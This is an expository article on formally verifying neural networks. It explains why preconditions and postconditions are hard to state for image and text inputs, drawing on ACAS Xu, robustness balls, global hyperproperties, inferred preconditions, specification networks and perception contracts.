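# Verifying neural networks over high-dimensional latent spaces: why preconditions and postconditions are hard to state and check

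## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove properties of trained neural networks. Each proof shows that every input satisfying one stated condition produces an output satisfying another. Testing can't guarantee this, because a tester runs the network on a finite list of inputs and learns nothing certain about the rest. The field grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer.

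Engineers have written down and proved such conditions for networks with a few physical inputs, but both steps are difficult for networks that take images or text as input.

### Networks, layers and representations

A neural network computes a function $f$ that takes $m$ numbers and returns $n$ numbers. A classifier of handwritten digits might take 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and return ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score.

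Inside, the network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. Much of the work on verification concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Writing $v_0$ for the input, layer $i$ computes

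$$v_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i v_{i-1} + b_i)$$

and the last layer usually omits the ReLU. In a feed-forward network the data passes through the layers once, with no loops. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification takes them as given.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The network computes the larger of its two inputs, exactly, for every pair of numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$, each followed by a ReLU, and the output adds the first two results and subtracts the third. On the input (3, 2), the hidden layer holds (1, 2, 0), which is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer, and the output is 3.

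Bollig then keeps the network's connections but replaces the weights with untidy ones like those training produces. The outputs become 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). This second network also appears to compute the maximum, at least approximately.

The term *latent space* has two meanings in this literature. One is the space in which a network's own representations lie, which has three dimensions in Bollig's example and often thousands in an image classifier. The other comes from generative models, which are networks that produce data. Such a model contains a decoder, a network that turns a short vector (the latent code) into an image or other data, and the latent space is the space of those codes. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the decoder is called the generator. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one in their report on the field's annual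 contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its input is a distance and four other numbers, and its output is a camera image of a vehicle at that distance.

### Preconditions and postconditions

The idea of a condition on inputs paired with a condition on outputs comes from ordinary programming. Take a program of two lines, adapted from an example of Albarghouthi's:

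```
y ← x + 1
r ← max(0, y)
```

Suppose a program computes $y = x + 1$ and returns $r = \max(0, y)$, and its author promises that $r \le 1$ whenever $x \le 0.1$. The condition on $x$ is the *precondition*, the condition on $r$ is the *postcondition*, and the two together are a *specification*. This specification is false. The input $x = 0.1$ is a *counterexample* because it meets the precondition but gives $r = 1.1$, which violates the postcondition. If the author tightens the precondition to $x \le 0$, the specification holds, and two steps prove it for infinitely many inputs, since $x \le 0$ gives $y \le 1$, and $y \le 1$ gives $\max(0, y) \le 1$.

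The program is already a neural network, with a single neuron, so the same scheme carries over without change. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem for a network $f$, a precondition $P$ and a postcondition $Q$ as

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{R}^m : \; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine whether a specification holds by searching for a counterexample, an $x$ such that $P(x)$ holds and $Q(f(x))$ does not. If it finds one, the specification is false, and if it proves that none exists, the specification is proved. Because the verifier checks whether a counterexample exists, "sat" (satisfiable) means the specification is violated and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means it holds.

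Bollig's second network shows why verification is useful. Suppose the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0 and 100, and the postcondition is that the output is at most 101. A network that computed the maximum to within 1 would satisfy this specification. All of Bollig's sample points pass, and so does the corner (100, 100), where the output is 99.31. But at (100, 0) the output is 107.9, which violates the postcondition.

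The specification becomes true if the limit is raised from 101 to 108. Over this square, the network follows one of three linear formulas, depending on which hidden neurons output zero, and the formulas reach at most about 99.5, 99.8 and 107.9, all below 108. Many verifiers for ReLU networks do this kind of case analysis on a larger scale, and exact checking takes a lot of computation because there are so many cases.

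### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it checks. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", and any verifier may reach its time limit (a *timeout*). Neither outcome is evidence for or against the property.

Two entries in the 2026 competition illustrate the distinction. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, first searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries to prove the property by computing limits on the network's outputs. It is sound but incomplete, because it returns "unknown" when the limits are too loose. SobolBox samples the network at many points, refines its estimate of the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a proof when the estimated range excludes a violation. Its developer describes such answers as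 "high-confidence but unsound", because an input between the samples may violate the property.

Each instance in the contest consists of a specification, a network and a timeout. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer receives a 150-point penalty.

Anybody can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claimed proof is much harder, and the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, therefore includes specifications with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Verifiers have bugs like other software, and Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results for eight of the thirteen tools, from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype whose developer partly blames a late bug. The count includes both wrong answers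 and missing counterexamples, so it overstates the number of incorrect proofs.

Rounding is a subtler problem. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that their algorithm for ReLU networks is sound and complete, but they implemented it with floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. They added checks on the accumulated error but say that these do not guarantee soundness.

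### ACAS Xu, where the method fits

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that has been the field's standard example ever since. The system reads sensor data about its own aircraft (the ownship) and another one nearby (the intruder) and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The developers originally kept the advisories in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing it with neural networks that took up under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad advisory in an encounter that wasn't simulated.

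Seven quantities describe an encounter. The developers chose five fixed values for one of them, the previous advisory, and nine for another, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and returns a score for each of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The networks are tiny by current standards, with six hidden layers and 300 ReLU neurons each.

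According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the properties came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. (They count nine properties; Katz and colleagues define ten.) Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network will not advise clear of conflict. Its precondition is five intervals:

| Input | Unit | Required by Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
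| Distance to the intruder | feet | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to the intruder, from the ownship's heading | radians | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's | radians | 3.10 or more (the maximum is π) |
| Speed of the ownship | feet per second | 980 or more |
| Speed of the intruder | feet per second | 960 or more |

Together the intervals describe a *hyper-rectangle*, a box in five dimensions. The postcondition compares the five output scores:

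$$y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}})$$

so at least one turn must score better than clear of conflict.

The engineers could write the precondition because each input measures one physical quantity. "Directly ahead" becomes an angle of at most 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees, to either side, and "moving towards" becomes a relative heading within about 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite. They could write the postcondition because each output has a fixed meaning and nobody disputes what a bad answer is. The aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and, at these speeds, close at roughly 1,940 feet per second. The engineers exempted three of the 45 networks, which apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away, presumably because carrying on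 is reasonable there.

Katz and colleagues proved Property 3 for all 42 remaining networks in a little under eight hours of computing. The result is narrow because it does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet, which is outside the box, and the postcondition does not specify which turn the network should choose. The result also does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. That would take a further proof about how they move, which Katz and colleagues leave to later work.

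Even with physical units and expert authors, a specification can be wrong. Property 2 says that for a distant and much slower intruder, the advisory "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. Inspection showed that the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and that this behaviour was acceptable. A counterexample to Property 8, by contrast, exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The verifier can't distinguish these two cases, so somebody who knows about aircraft has to examine the counterexamples. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

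Checking has become faster. Some of the original ACAS Xu runs took days, and others never finished. The competition still uses the benchmark, which has 186 instances, and Ladner and colleagues now allow 116 seconds for each.

### Local robustness

An image classifier offers no such foothold. Its first input is the brightness of the top-left pixel, and no fact about cats translates into a limit on that number. The property that most researchers verify instead is *local robustness*: all inputs within a small distance of a given input receive the same answer. For an input $x_0$ and a radius $\epsilon$,

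$$\forall x : \; \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(f(x)) = \text{label}(f(x_0))$$

The expression $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate. The precondition therefore lets every pixel move up or down by as much as $\epsilon$, independently of the others, which again makes a hyper-rectangle, this time with equal sides and $x_0$ at its centre. (Cordeiro and colleagues use a variant in which the output vector must stay close to its original value, and the label doesn't come into it.)

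The definition also applies to ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues tested one of the networks for robustness around five arbitrary inputs, using five radii between 0.01 and 0.1. For one input, they proved the network robust at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. For another, they proved it robust at all five radii, but the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest radius and about four hours at the largest.

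Unlike Property 3, this property takes little knowledge to state. The precondition needs an example and a number, and the postcondition refers only to the network's answer at that example. The formula looks the same whether the coordinates are pixels or sound samples. Albarghouthi gives this generality as one reason robustness is the most-studied property of neural networks. The other is that networks are notoriously bad at it. Around 2013, researchers found that they could change a classifier's answer by altering an image in ways no person would notice.

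The guarantee is therefore limited. The proof can succeed even if the network is wrong, for example if it labels every image in the box a dog when the original photograph shows a cat. A photograph of the same cat from another angle will almost certainly lie outside the box. Real images occupy a small part of the input space, called the *data manifold*. Nobody has defined this manifold formally, so nobody can say how much of it a collection of such boxes covers.

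### Stating a condition and checking it

Verification can fail because a property is hard to state or because it is hard to check. Property 7 of ACAS Xu is easy to state: when loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away and the previous advisory was clear of conflict, the network never advises a strong turn. But the precondition covers a very large range of inputs, with every angle, speeds up to 1,200 feet per second and distances up to 60,760 feet. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried to check the property on a single network of 300 neurons and ran out of time.

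A verifier cannot check the claim "This network recognises cats" because there is no precondition $P$ or postcondition $Q$ to give it. A smaller network or a faster computer would not help. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down which pictures show a cat would probably not need the network.

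## Preconditions: describing the inputs a guarantee should cover

A guarantee should cover the inputs that a network receives in use. For images and text, those inputs form the data manifold, a small part of the input space for which nobody has a formula. Any precondition that someone writes down is therefore an approximation that leaves out some real inputs, includes unrealistic ones, or does both. This argument largely holds, though every premise needs a qualification.

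### The data manifold

Cordeiro and colleagues think a specification should cover only the manifold. They argue that, by definition, a network never receives other inputs in normal operation, and that if one does occur, there is no reason to require any particular behaviour. This argument depends on what counts as normal operation. A cracked lens or an attacker can produce images that no working camera would. If an attacker can change each pixel of a photograph by a small amount, the guarantee has to cover every real photograph and all its altered versions. That set is larger than the manifold, but describing it still requires describing the manifold first.

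For images, the manifold is a small part of the input space. Filling a 28-by-28 grid with random brightness values produces grey static, and a person could do this for a lifetime without getting a recognisable digit. Networks with a few physical inputs are different. In ACAS Xu, most combinations of distance, angle and speed describe an encounter that two aircraft could have. In such cases the precondition can be the whole input space. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two networks that each take five numbers between 0 and 1. The precondition allows every value in that range, and the postcondition is that the two outputs differ by at most 0.125.

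No one has a formula known to match the set of real images. People can write formulas that every real image satisfies, such as "each pixel lies between 0 and 1", but static satisfies that one too. They can also train a second network to recognise valid images, or take the images that a decoder produces from a box of latent codes. Either method gives an exact mathematical description of some set, but someone would still have to show that this set matches the real images. For a trained recogniser, that means guaranteeing the accuracy of the second network. Alberti and colleagues consider functional specifications for images and text often impractical.

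### Balls around examples

The usual substitute extends local robustness from one example to a whole dataset. Given examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a radius $\epsilon$, the precondition is

$$P(x) \;:\; \|x - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ for at least one } i$$

Researchers call the region around each example a *ball*, although it is the same hyper-rectangle as in local robustness, with sides of length $2\epsilon$. The verifier checks the balls one at a time, and the required answer for each is the label of the example at its centre. At a minute per ball, checking 60,000 balls would take one computer about six weeks. Datasets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items, too many to copy into a specification by hand, so newer specification languages let engineers refer to the dataset file instead.

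How much do the balls cover? Take images of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so that the input space is a cube of volume 1. A ball of radius 0.03 is 0.06 wide in each direction, and it fills at most

$$0.06^{784} = 10^{784 \log_{10} 0.06} \approx 10^{-958}$$

of the cube. (It fills less if the image has black or white pixels, because half the interval around such a pixel falls outside the permitted range.) MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, and balls around all of them fill at most $10^{-953}$ of the cube. With five inputs the situation is completely different. A ball of the same radius fills about eight parts in ten million, and a grid of $17^5$ balls, about 1.4 million, covers the whole space. The same grid in 784 dimensions needs about $10^{965}$ balls.

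Coverage should be measured by the probability that the next real image lands in a ball, which has little to do with volume. Nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like static, which don't need a guarantee. A set can therefore have almost no volume and still contain almost every image the network will receive.

This objection is correct, but it leads back to the original problem, because computing that probability requires the distribution of real images, which nobody can write down. Researchers can estimate the probability by collecting new images and counting how many lie within 0.03 of a training image at every pixel. For handwriting, the count would presumably be close to zero, since a single pixel that differs by more than 0.03 puts an image outside the ball. The estimate would be a statistical statement about coverage, which a proof about the balls does not provide.

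When a digit moves one pixel to the side, pixels along the edge of the stroke switch between black and white, so some coordinates change by nearly 1, more than thirty times the radius. Turning a car's camera by a few degrees shifts every edge in the picture, and rain puts bright streaks over dark road. All these images lie far outside the ball, even though a person hardly notices the moved digit and the driver still has to recognise the road. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) write in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that local robustness "cannot generalize to unseen inputs".

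Larger balls don't solve this. An image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every other image in the cube. At radius 0.5, robustness around a picture of a 3 would require the network to label this grey image 3, and robustness around a picture of an 8 would require the label 8. No network that tells the two pictures apart can satisfy both. Even at this radius, the ball still wouldn't contain the shifted digit.

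The balls also include many images that real cameras never produce. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, and a radius of 0.03 permits seven levels up or down. One ball can therefore contain up to $15^{784}$, or about $10^{922}$, different images, almost all of which are the original with independent speckle added to each pixel. Some of these speckle patterns change the network's answer. This matters if an attacker might send one, but without an attacker, a network can fail the specification because of an image it would never receive.

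### Specifications for the whole input space

Another option is to cover the entire cube, which contains every real image, instead of looking for the manifold. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, call a specification that does this global. A global specification avoids the problem of describing the real images, but it no longer has a labelled example to supply the right answer. For an image classifier, it therefore usually compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs. A condition of this kind is called a *hyperproperty*.

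Boetius and Leue point out that the obvious requirement, that any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other receive the same class, forces the network to give every input the same class. A picture of a cat can turn into a picture of a dog through a series of steps smaller than $\epsilon$, and because each step has to preserve the class, the dog ends up in the same class as the cat.

Researchers have weakened the condition in several ways. One is to limit how far the output scores may move instead of fixing the class. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use this version. For an input region $\Omega$ and an output $\ell$, it requires

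$$\forall x, x' \in \Omega : \; \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x')| \le \delta$$

Another version gives the classifier an extra output meaning "not robust here" and exempts any pair of inputs in which either receives that output. Boetius and Leue note that this permits erratic behaviour on noise far from the manifold, which may be desirable.

They also show how an ordinary verifier can handle these comparisons. A small auxiliary network turns each point of a hyper-rectangle into the inputs that need comparing, for example an arbitrary image and a slightly altered copy. Copies of the original network process these inputs, and a second auxiliary network computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the condition holds. Together the pieces form one large network, and the verifier has to prove that the large network's output is never negative. The engineer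 builds the auxiliary networks by hand from operations such as maxima and absolute values, so they express the condition exactly.

The scheme can express monotonicity (raising one input never raises a certain output) and Lipschitz continuity (the output changes by at most a constant $K$ times the change in the input). It can also express dependency fairness, which requires the network to assign the same class to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. Boetius and Leue consider this property too simple, since a developer can satisfy it just by withholding the attribute from the network. They ran no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how large a network the scheme can handle.

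*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on size. Its tool, TwoSafe, checks a version of global robustness that depends on the classifier's confidence. The softmax function turns the classifier's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the *confidence* is the largest of these. The asymmetric form requires that if the confidence at one input exceeds a threshold $\tau$, every input within $\epsilon$ of it receives the same class. The symmetric form requires two such inputs to receive the same class only when the confidence exceeds $\tau$ at both, which suits a system that passes uncertain cases to a person.

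Athavale and colleagues had previously handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons. The table lists the lowest thresholds at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours. A lower threshold gives a stronger guarantee because more inputs exceed it.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Radius $\epsilon$ | Lowest $\tau$, asymmetric | Lowest $\tau$, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
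| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The activity network is the most impressive case because the proof covers its whole normalised input space, in which each of 561 sensor measurements ranges from −1 to 1. The proof took 1.4 seconds at the smaller radius. The network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. For ACAS Xu, a network with only five inputs, the proof at 0.7 took nearly two hours, even though Athavale and colleagues confined three of the inputs to narrow intervals. The radii are tiny. A change of 0.001 is one two-thousandth of a sensor's range, and at a radius of 0.01 TwoSafe found a counterexample for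 the activity network with $\tau$ at 0.6.

The threshold also creates a problem because it makes the network's own output part of the condition that decides which inputs the guarantee covers. A network whose confidence never exceeds 0.99 satisfies the property at 0.99 without having to give any pair of inputs the same answer. A network that answers "walking" for every input satisfies it too.

Fukuda and colleagues verify larger networks, with 305 to 9,518 neurons, but their image results, though described as global, each cover only a box around a single seed image. This box is the region $\Omega$ for digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs, and for the first two datasets each pixel may change by at most 12/256, or about 0.05. The specification compares pairs of images within the box, so it has the same coverage problem as a ball. Their tool, SABRE, together with the faster method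 it runs first, solved 319 of 817 problems, including 109 of 230 on ACAS Xu and 33 of 158 on the colour photographs.

Even if verifiers could handle much larger networks, there would still be few global properties to check. An engineer may know that predicted risk should rise with blood pressure and can specify this as monotonicity. There are no such rules for single pixels, so global specifications for images mostly require stability, on random noise as well as on photographs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) restricts global robustness to "meaningful" inputs, which it describes with probabilistic programs (programs that make random choices). The guarantee is probabilistic, and someone still has to write a program that describes the meaningful inputs.

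### Preconditions inferred from data or from a trained network

If nobody can write the precondition, a program might be able to infer it, most simply from the training data. The program could record the lowest and highest value of each input and use the box defined by these ranges as the precondition. This gives a rough check against absurd values in a table of patient records. With handwritten digits, however, the box allows almost any pattern of static in the middle of the frame, because nearly every pixel there is black in some training image and white in another.

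Other methods derive the precondition from the trained network. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) uses an idea from program verification, the *weakest precondition*, which is the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees a given postcondition. For the one-neuron program $r = \max(0, x+1)$ and the postcondition $r \le 1$, the weakest precondition is $x \le 0$. The paper's tool, DeepInfer, starts from a condition on the network's prediction and works backwards, layer by layer, to a limit on each input feature.

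Working backwards through a layer means undoing a matrix multiplication. Most weight matrices have no inverse, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation. As a result, an input can meet the inferred condition and still produce an output that violates the postcondition. Ahmed and colleagues count how often new inputs violate the condition and use the counts to predict whether the network's answers are correct. They don't use the condition in a proof.

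They tested 29 small networks on tables of data about diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit, with 8 to 28 features. They report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions, and of 0.98 between satisfied conditions and correct ones. These figures compare totals across networks, and the test sets differ in size, with 2,116 rows for the bank data and at most 292 for the others. A larger test set produces more violations and more errors, however good the condition is. Among the twelve bank networks alone, the published counts of violations and errors have a correlation of about −0.4.

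The weakness is clearer in individual networks. For one house-price network, none of the 292 test inputs violated the inferred condition on any feature, yet 147 of the predictions were wrong. For one diabetes network, none of the 153 inputs violated the condition, but 54 predictions were wrong. For a credit network, however, more than half of the checks on individual features failed, although 198 of 200 predictions were correct.

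In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) learn preconditions from the network's representations. Their tool runs the network on a dataset, records the neuron values at a hidden layer, and trains a decision tree on those values to predict whether the postcondition holds. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a candidate rule. They then test the rules on fresh data. On MNIST, one rule for the digit 2 was correct for 95 per cent of the test images that satisfied it, but it covered only 18 per cent of the images it should have. A rule for the digit 5 made no mistakes on the test set and covered 78 per cent.

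Prophecy can also pass a rule to a verifier. It first draws boxes around the inputs and neuron values that support the rule and tries to prove the postcondition for that region. If this fails, it narrows the neuron values to those of a single example. If that also fails, it narrows the input to that example too. The last attempt always succeeds because it amounts to running the network once, but its precondition covers only a single input.

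*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) searches for the largest region of inputs it can prove safe. It computes the adversarial examples nearest to a starting point, which limit the size of a safe ball, and combines many such balls. The resulting region gives a guarantee, unlike DeepInfer's condition. Preimage methods work towards a similar result by approximating the set of inputs that lead to a chosen output.

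All methods that derive a precondition from the network describe how the network behaves, which may not be what its designers wanted. Better mathematics won't remove this limitation. Suppose an ACAS Xu network wrongly advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead at 1,700 feet. The engineers' Property 3 covers that distance, so the verifier reports a counterexample. An exact method that infers the precondition from the network would exclude the encounter, and the proof would succeed despite the wrong advice. Gopinath and colleagues accurately call their rules "likely specifications of the model".

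Comparing an inferred region with an independent requirement such as Property 3 can still expose the fault. No such requirement exists for photographs, so whoever inspects the region has to judge whether the network ought to handle the excluded images.

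## Postconditions: saying what a correct output is

Even with an exact description of every image that a car's camera will ever take, a verifier couldn't prove that the car's network recognises pedestrians. It would also need a postcondition specifying which of those images show a pedestrian.

A program is *functionally correct* if it computes exactly the mathematical function that its author intended. Turing could prove this of his factorial routine because mathematicians had already defined the factorial. The lookup table that ACAS Xu's networks replace comes close to being such a definition. But nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, and Albarghouthi calls proving functional correctness in such cases "an unrealistic task".

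### Why a pedestrian has no formula

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point as Bollig, using stop signs instead of cats. A formula for "this image shows a stop sign" would have to describe the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who had such a formula would not need machine learning to recognise stop signs.

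That last step doesn't always follow, since a test for right answers is sometimes much easier to write than a program that finds them. For example, it is easy to check that two primes multiply to a given number, but finding the primes can take a computer years. The conclusion still holds for stop signs, because nobody has a test for those either.

Correct outputs are hard to specify partly because the image doesn't determine the right answer. A life-size photograph of a woman on the back of a bus can produce the same pixels as a woman standing in the road. "Pedestrian" is correct only in the second case, so no condition on the pixels and the output gets both cases right. Correctness depends on what is in the street, which doesn't appear in $P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$. A hand-written detector would have the same problem.

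In practice, developers use labelled examples instead of a definition. If the labels are correct, they give the right output for each image in the dataset, but they don't specify the right output for any other image.

Engineers can still specify some things that a good network should or shouldn't do. A speed limit for a factory robot is easy to write down because the output is a speed. Albarghouthi also lists *consistency*, meaning that the answers should respect basic facts about the world. If a network describes how the objects in a picture are stacked, its answers should satisfy

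$$\text{on}(A, B) \wedge \text{on}(B, C) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{on}(C, A)$$

because a pile of objects can't go round in a circle. An engineer can write this postcondition without defining what a stack looks like, since it refers only to outputs. It is also weak. A network that describes every pile upside down satisfies it, and so does one that never finds anything stacked.

### Comparing one output with another

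Robustness properties avoid defining the right answer by comparing a network's outputs on similar inputs. Monotonicity works in much the same way. A bank might require that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an applicant's credit score. For input $i$ this means

$$\forall x, x' : \; x_i \le x'_i \,\wedge\, x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \ne i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

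This formula doesn't determine what anyone's score should be. A network that gives every applicant the same score is monotone, perfectly robust, and fair in the sense that the score never depends on sex or race. This useless network satisfies any specification made up only of such properties, so a bank would still have to test how accurate the scores are.

A postcondition that compares the network with a second network usually rules out a constant network. Two networks $f$ and $g$ are *equivalent up to $\delta$* if, on every permitted input, each output of $f$ differs from the corresponding output of $g$ by at most $\delta$. Engineers want this guarantee after they retrain a network or compress it, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. If the highest score of $f$ leads every other score by more than $2\delta$, then $g$ picks the same label, because each score moves by at most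 $\delta$ and the gap between two scores therefore shrinks by at most $2\delta$.

An equivalence postcondition defines the correct output as whatever the old network produces, including its mistakes. If the old network confidently misses cyclists at dusk, any network with close enough outputs will miss them too.

The proofs are also hard to get. When Alberti and colleagues tried to check their pair of five-input networks, every verifier timed out. Xie and colleagues compared pairs of networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs, with at most 105 hidden neurons each and tolerances from 0.05 to 0.14, and found counterexamples in every case. This is unsurprising because the specification covered the whole input space, including random noise on which nobody had trained the networks to agree.

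### Using a second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues propose a way to put "stop sign" into a specification without defining it. Let $f$ be a network that receives the picture from a car's front camera and chooses between steering left, steering right, accelerating and decelerating. Developers train another network, $g$, to answer whether a picture contains a stop sign. The requirement becomes

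$$\forall x : \; g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

They call $g$ a *specification network*, and they call specifications of this kind *neuro-symbolic* because they combine networks with logic. A verifier can handle the formula because it can treat two networks side by side as one larger set of equations. The prototype is a version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, modified to accept more than one network at a time.

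A specification network can also help with the precondition. An *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it tends to do this badly for inputs unlike its training data. If $g$ is an autoencoder, the condition $\|x - g(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ selects inputs that resemble the training data, and the verifier needs to check only those.

The experiments comprised 2,200 verification tasks on digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign, each with a half-hour limit. One property required $f$ to output a given class whenever $g$ detected that class. For the digits, one task timed out and Marabou found counterexamples in the others. For the traffic signs, Marabou proved the property every time, but Xie and colleagues believe that these proofs are vacuous. They had reduced the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels, and $g$ apparently failed to detect its sign. If $g$ never detects the sign,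 the property holds whatever $f$ outputs. Developers can easily guard against this by running $g$ on some pictures of the sign, since a single detection shows that the condition can be met.

Another property used the autoencoder and required $f$ to be confident about inputs that resemble the training data. It failed on both datasets at every setting, though nobody had trained the networks to satisfy it. Without the autoencoder, the verifier often returned random noise as counterexamples, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that looked close to a real digit. They judge the counterexamples found with the autoencoder far more meaningful, although they print only two.

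The main objection is that $g$ may be wrong, and this would remain true with larger networks and sharper pictures. If $g$ misses a stop sign behind a branch, $f$ may accelerate past the sign without violating the specification. $g$ may also detect a stop sign in static, in which case $f$ has to brake, and a verifier will report a counterexample if it doesn't. Verifying $g$ first would require a definition of a stop sign, and the developers trained $g$ because they had none. A third network that checked $g$ would also need checking.

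A proof of the formula is still useful, because it means that $f$ can fail to brake for a stop sign only if $g$ misses the sign too. On any collection of photographs, $f$ therefore misses no more signs than $g$ does. Suppose a regulator tests $g$ on a private collection and finds that it misses one sign in 10,000. If a manufacturer proves the formula for its own network, that network misses at most one sign in 10,000 on the same collection, even though the manufacturer hasn't seen it. However, this limit comes from the regulator's test, and the regulator could have tested each manufacturer's network directly. The formula also allows needless braking, so a network that always decelerates satisfies it.

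Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or public repositories might supply specification networks. They advise developers who train their own to use different data from that used to train $f$, and preferably a different architecture. This makes the two networks less likely to learn the same mistake, but a proof can't detect a mistake they share.

### Deriving the requirement from the whole system

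"The car stays in its lane" is much easier to define than "this image shows a lane". An engineer can specify the whole vehicle's behaviour in metres and seconds, then work out how accurate the perception network has to be for the vehicle to behave that way. This accuracy requirement is called a *perception contract*. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the limit.

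A toy example shows the calculation. Let $x$ be the car's position in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and let $\hat{x}$ be the network's estimate of $x$ from the camera image. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimate:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.5\,\hat{x}$$

The car is safe as long as $x$ lies between −0.9 and 0.9. From a safe position, the next position is also safe exactly when $-0.9 \le x - 0.5\,\hat{x} \le 0.9$, which rearranges to

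$$2x - 1.8 \;\le\; \hat{x} \;\le\; 2x + 1.8$$

This range is the contract. At the centre of the lane, the network may be wrong by 1.8 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where $x = 0.9$, any estimate from 0 to 3.6 is acceptable, so the network may greatly overestimate the car's distance from the centre but may not place the car to the left of it. The calculation shows, without using any pixels, that the car never leaves the lane if it starts in a safe position and every estimate stays within the contract.

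*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a general definition of a contract $M$, which assigns a set of estimates to each true state of the vehicle. The perception network's actual estimate must always lie in that set, at least over some part of the relevant environment. The whole system must also stay safe if any other estimate in the set replaces the actual one. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) notes that these requirements conflict. The network's estimates can easily stay within a wide set, but such a set may contain estimates that lead to a crash.

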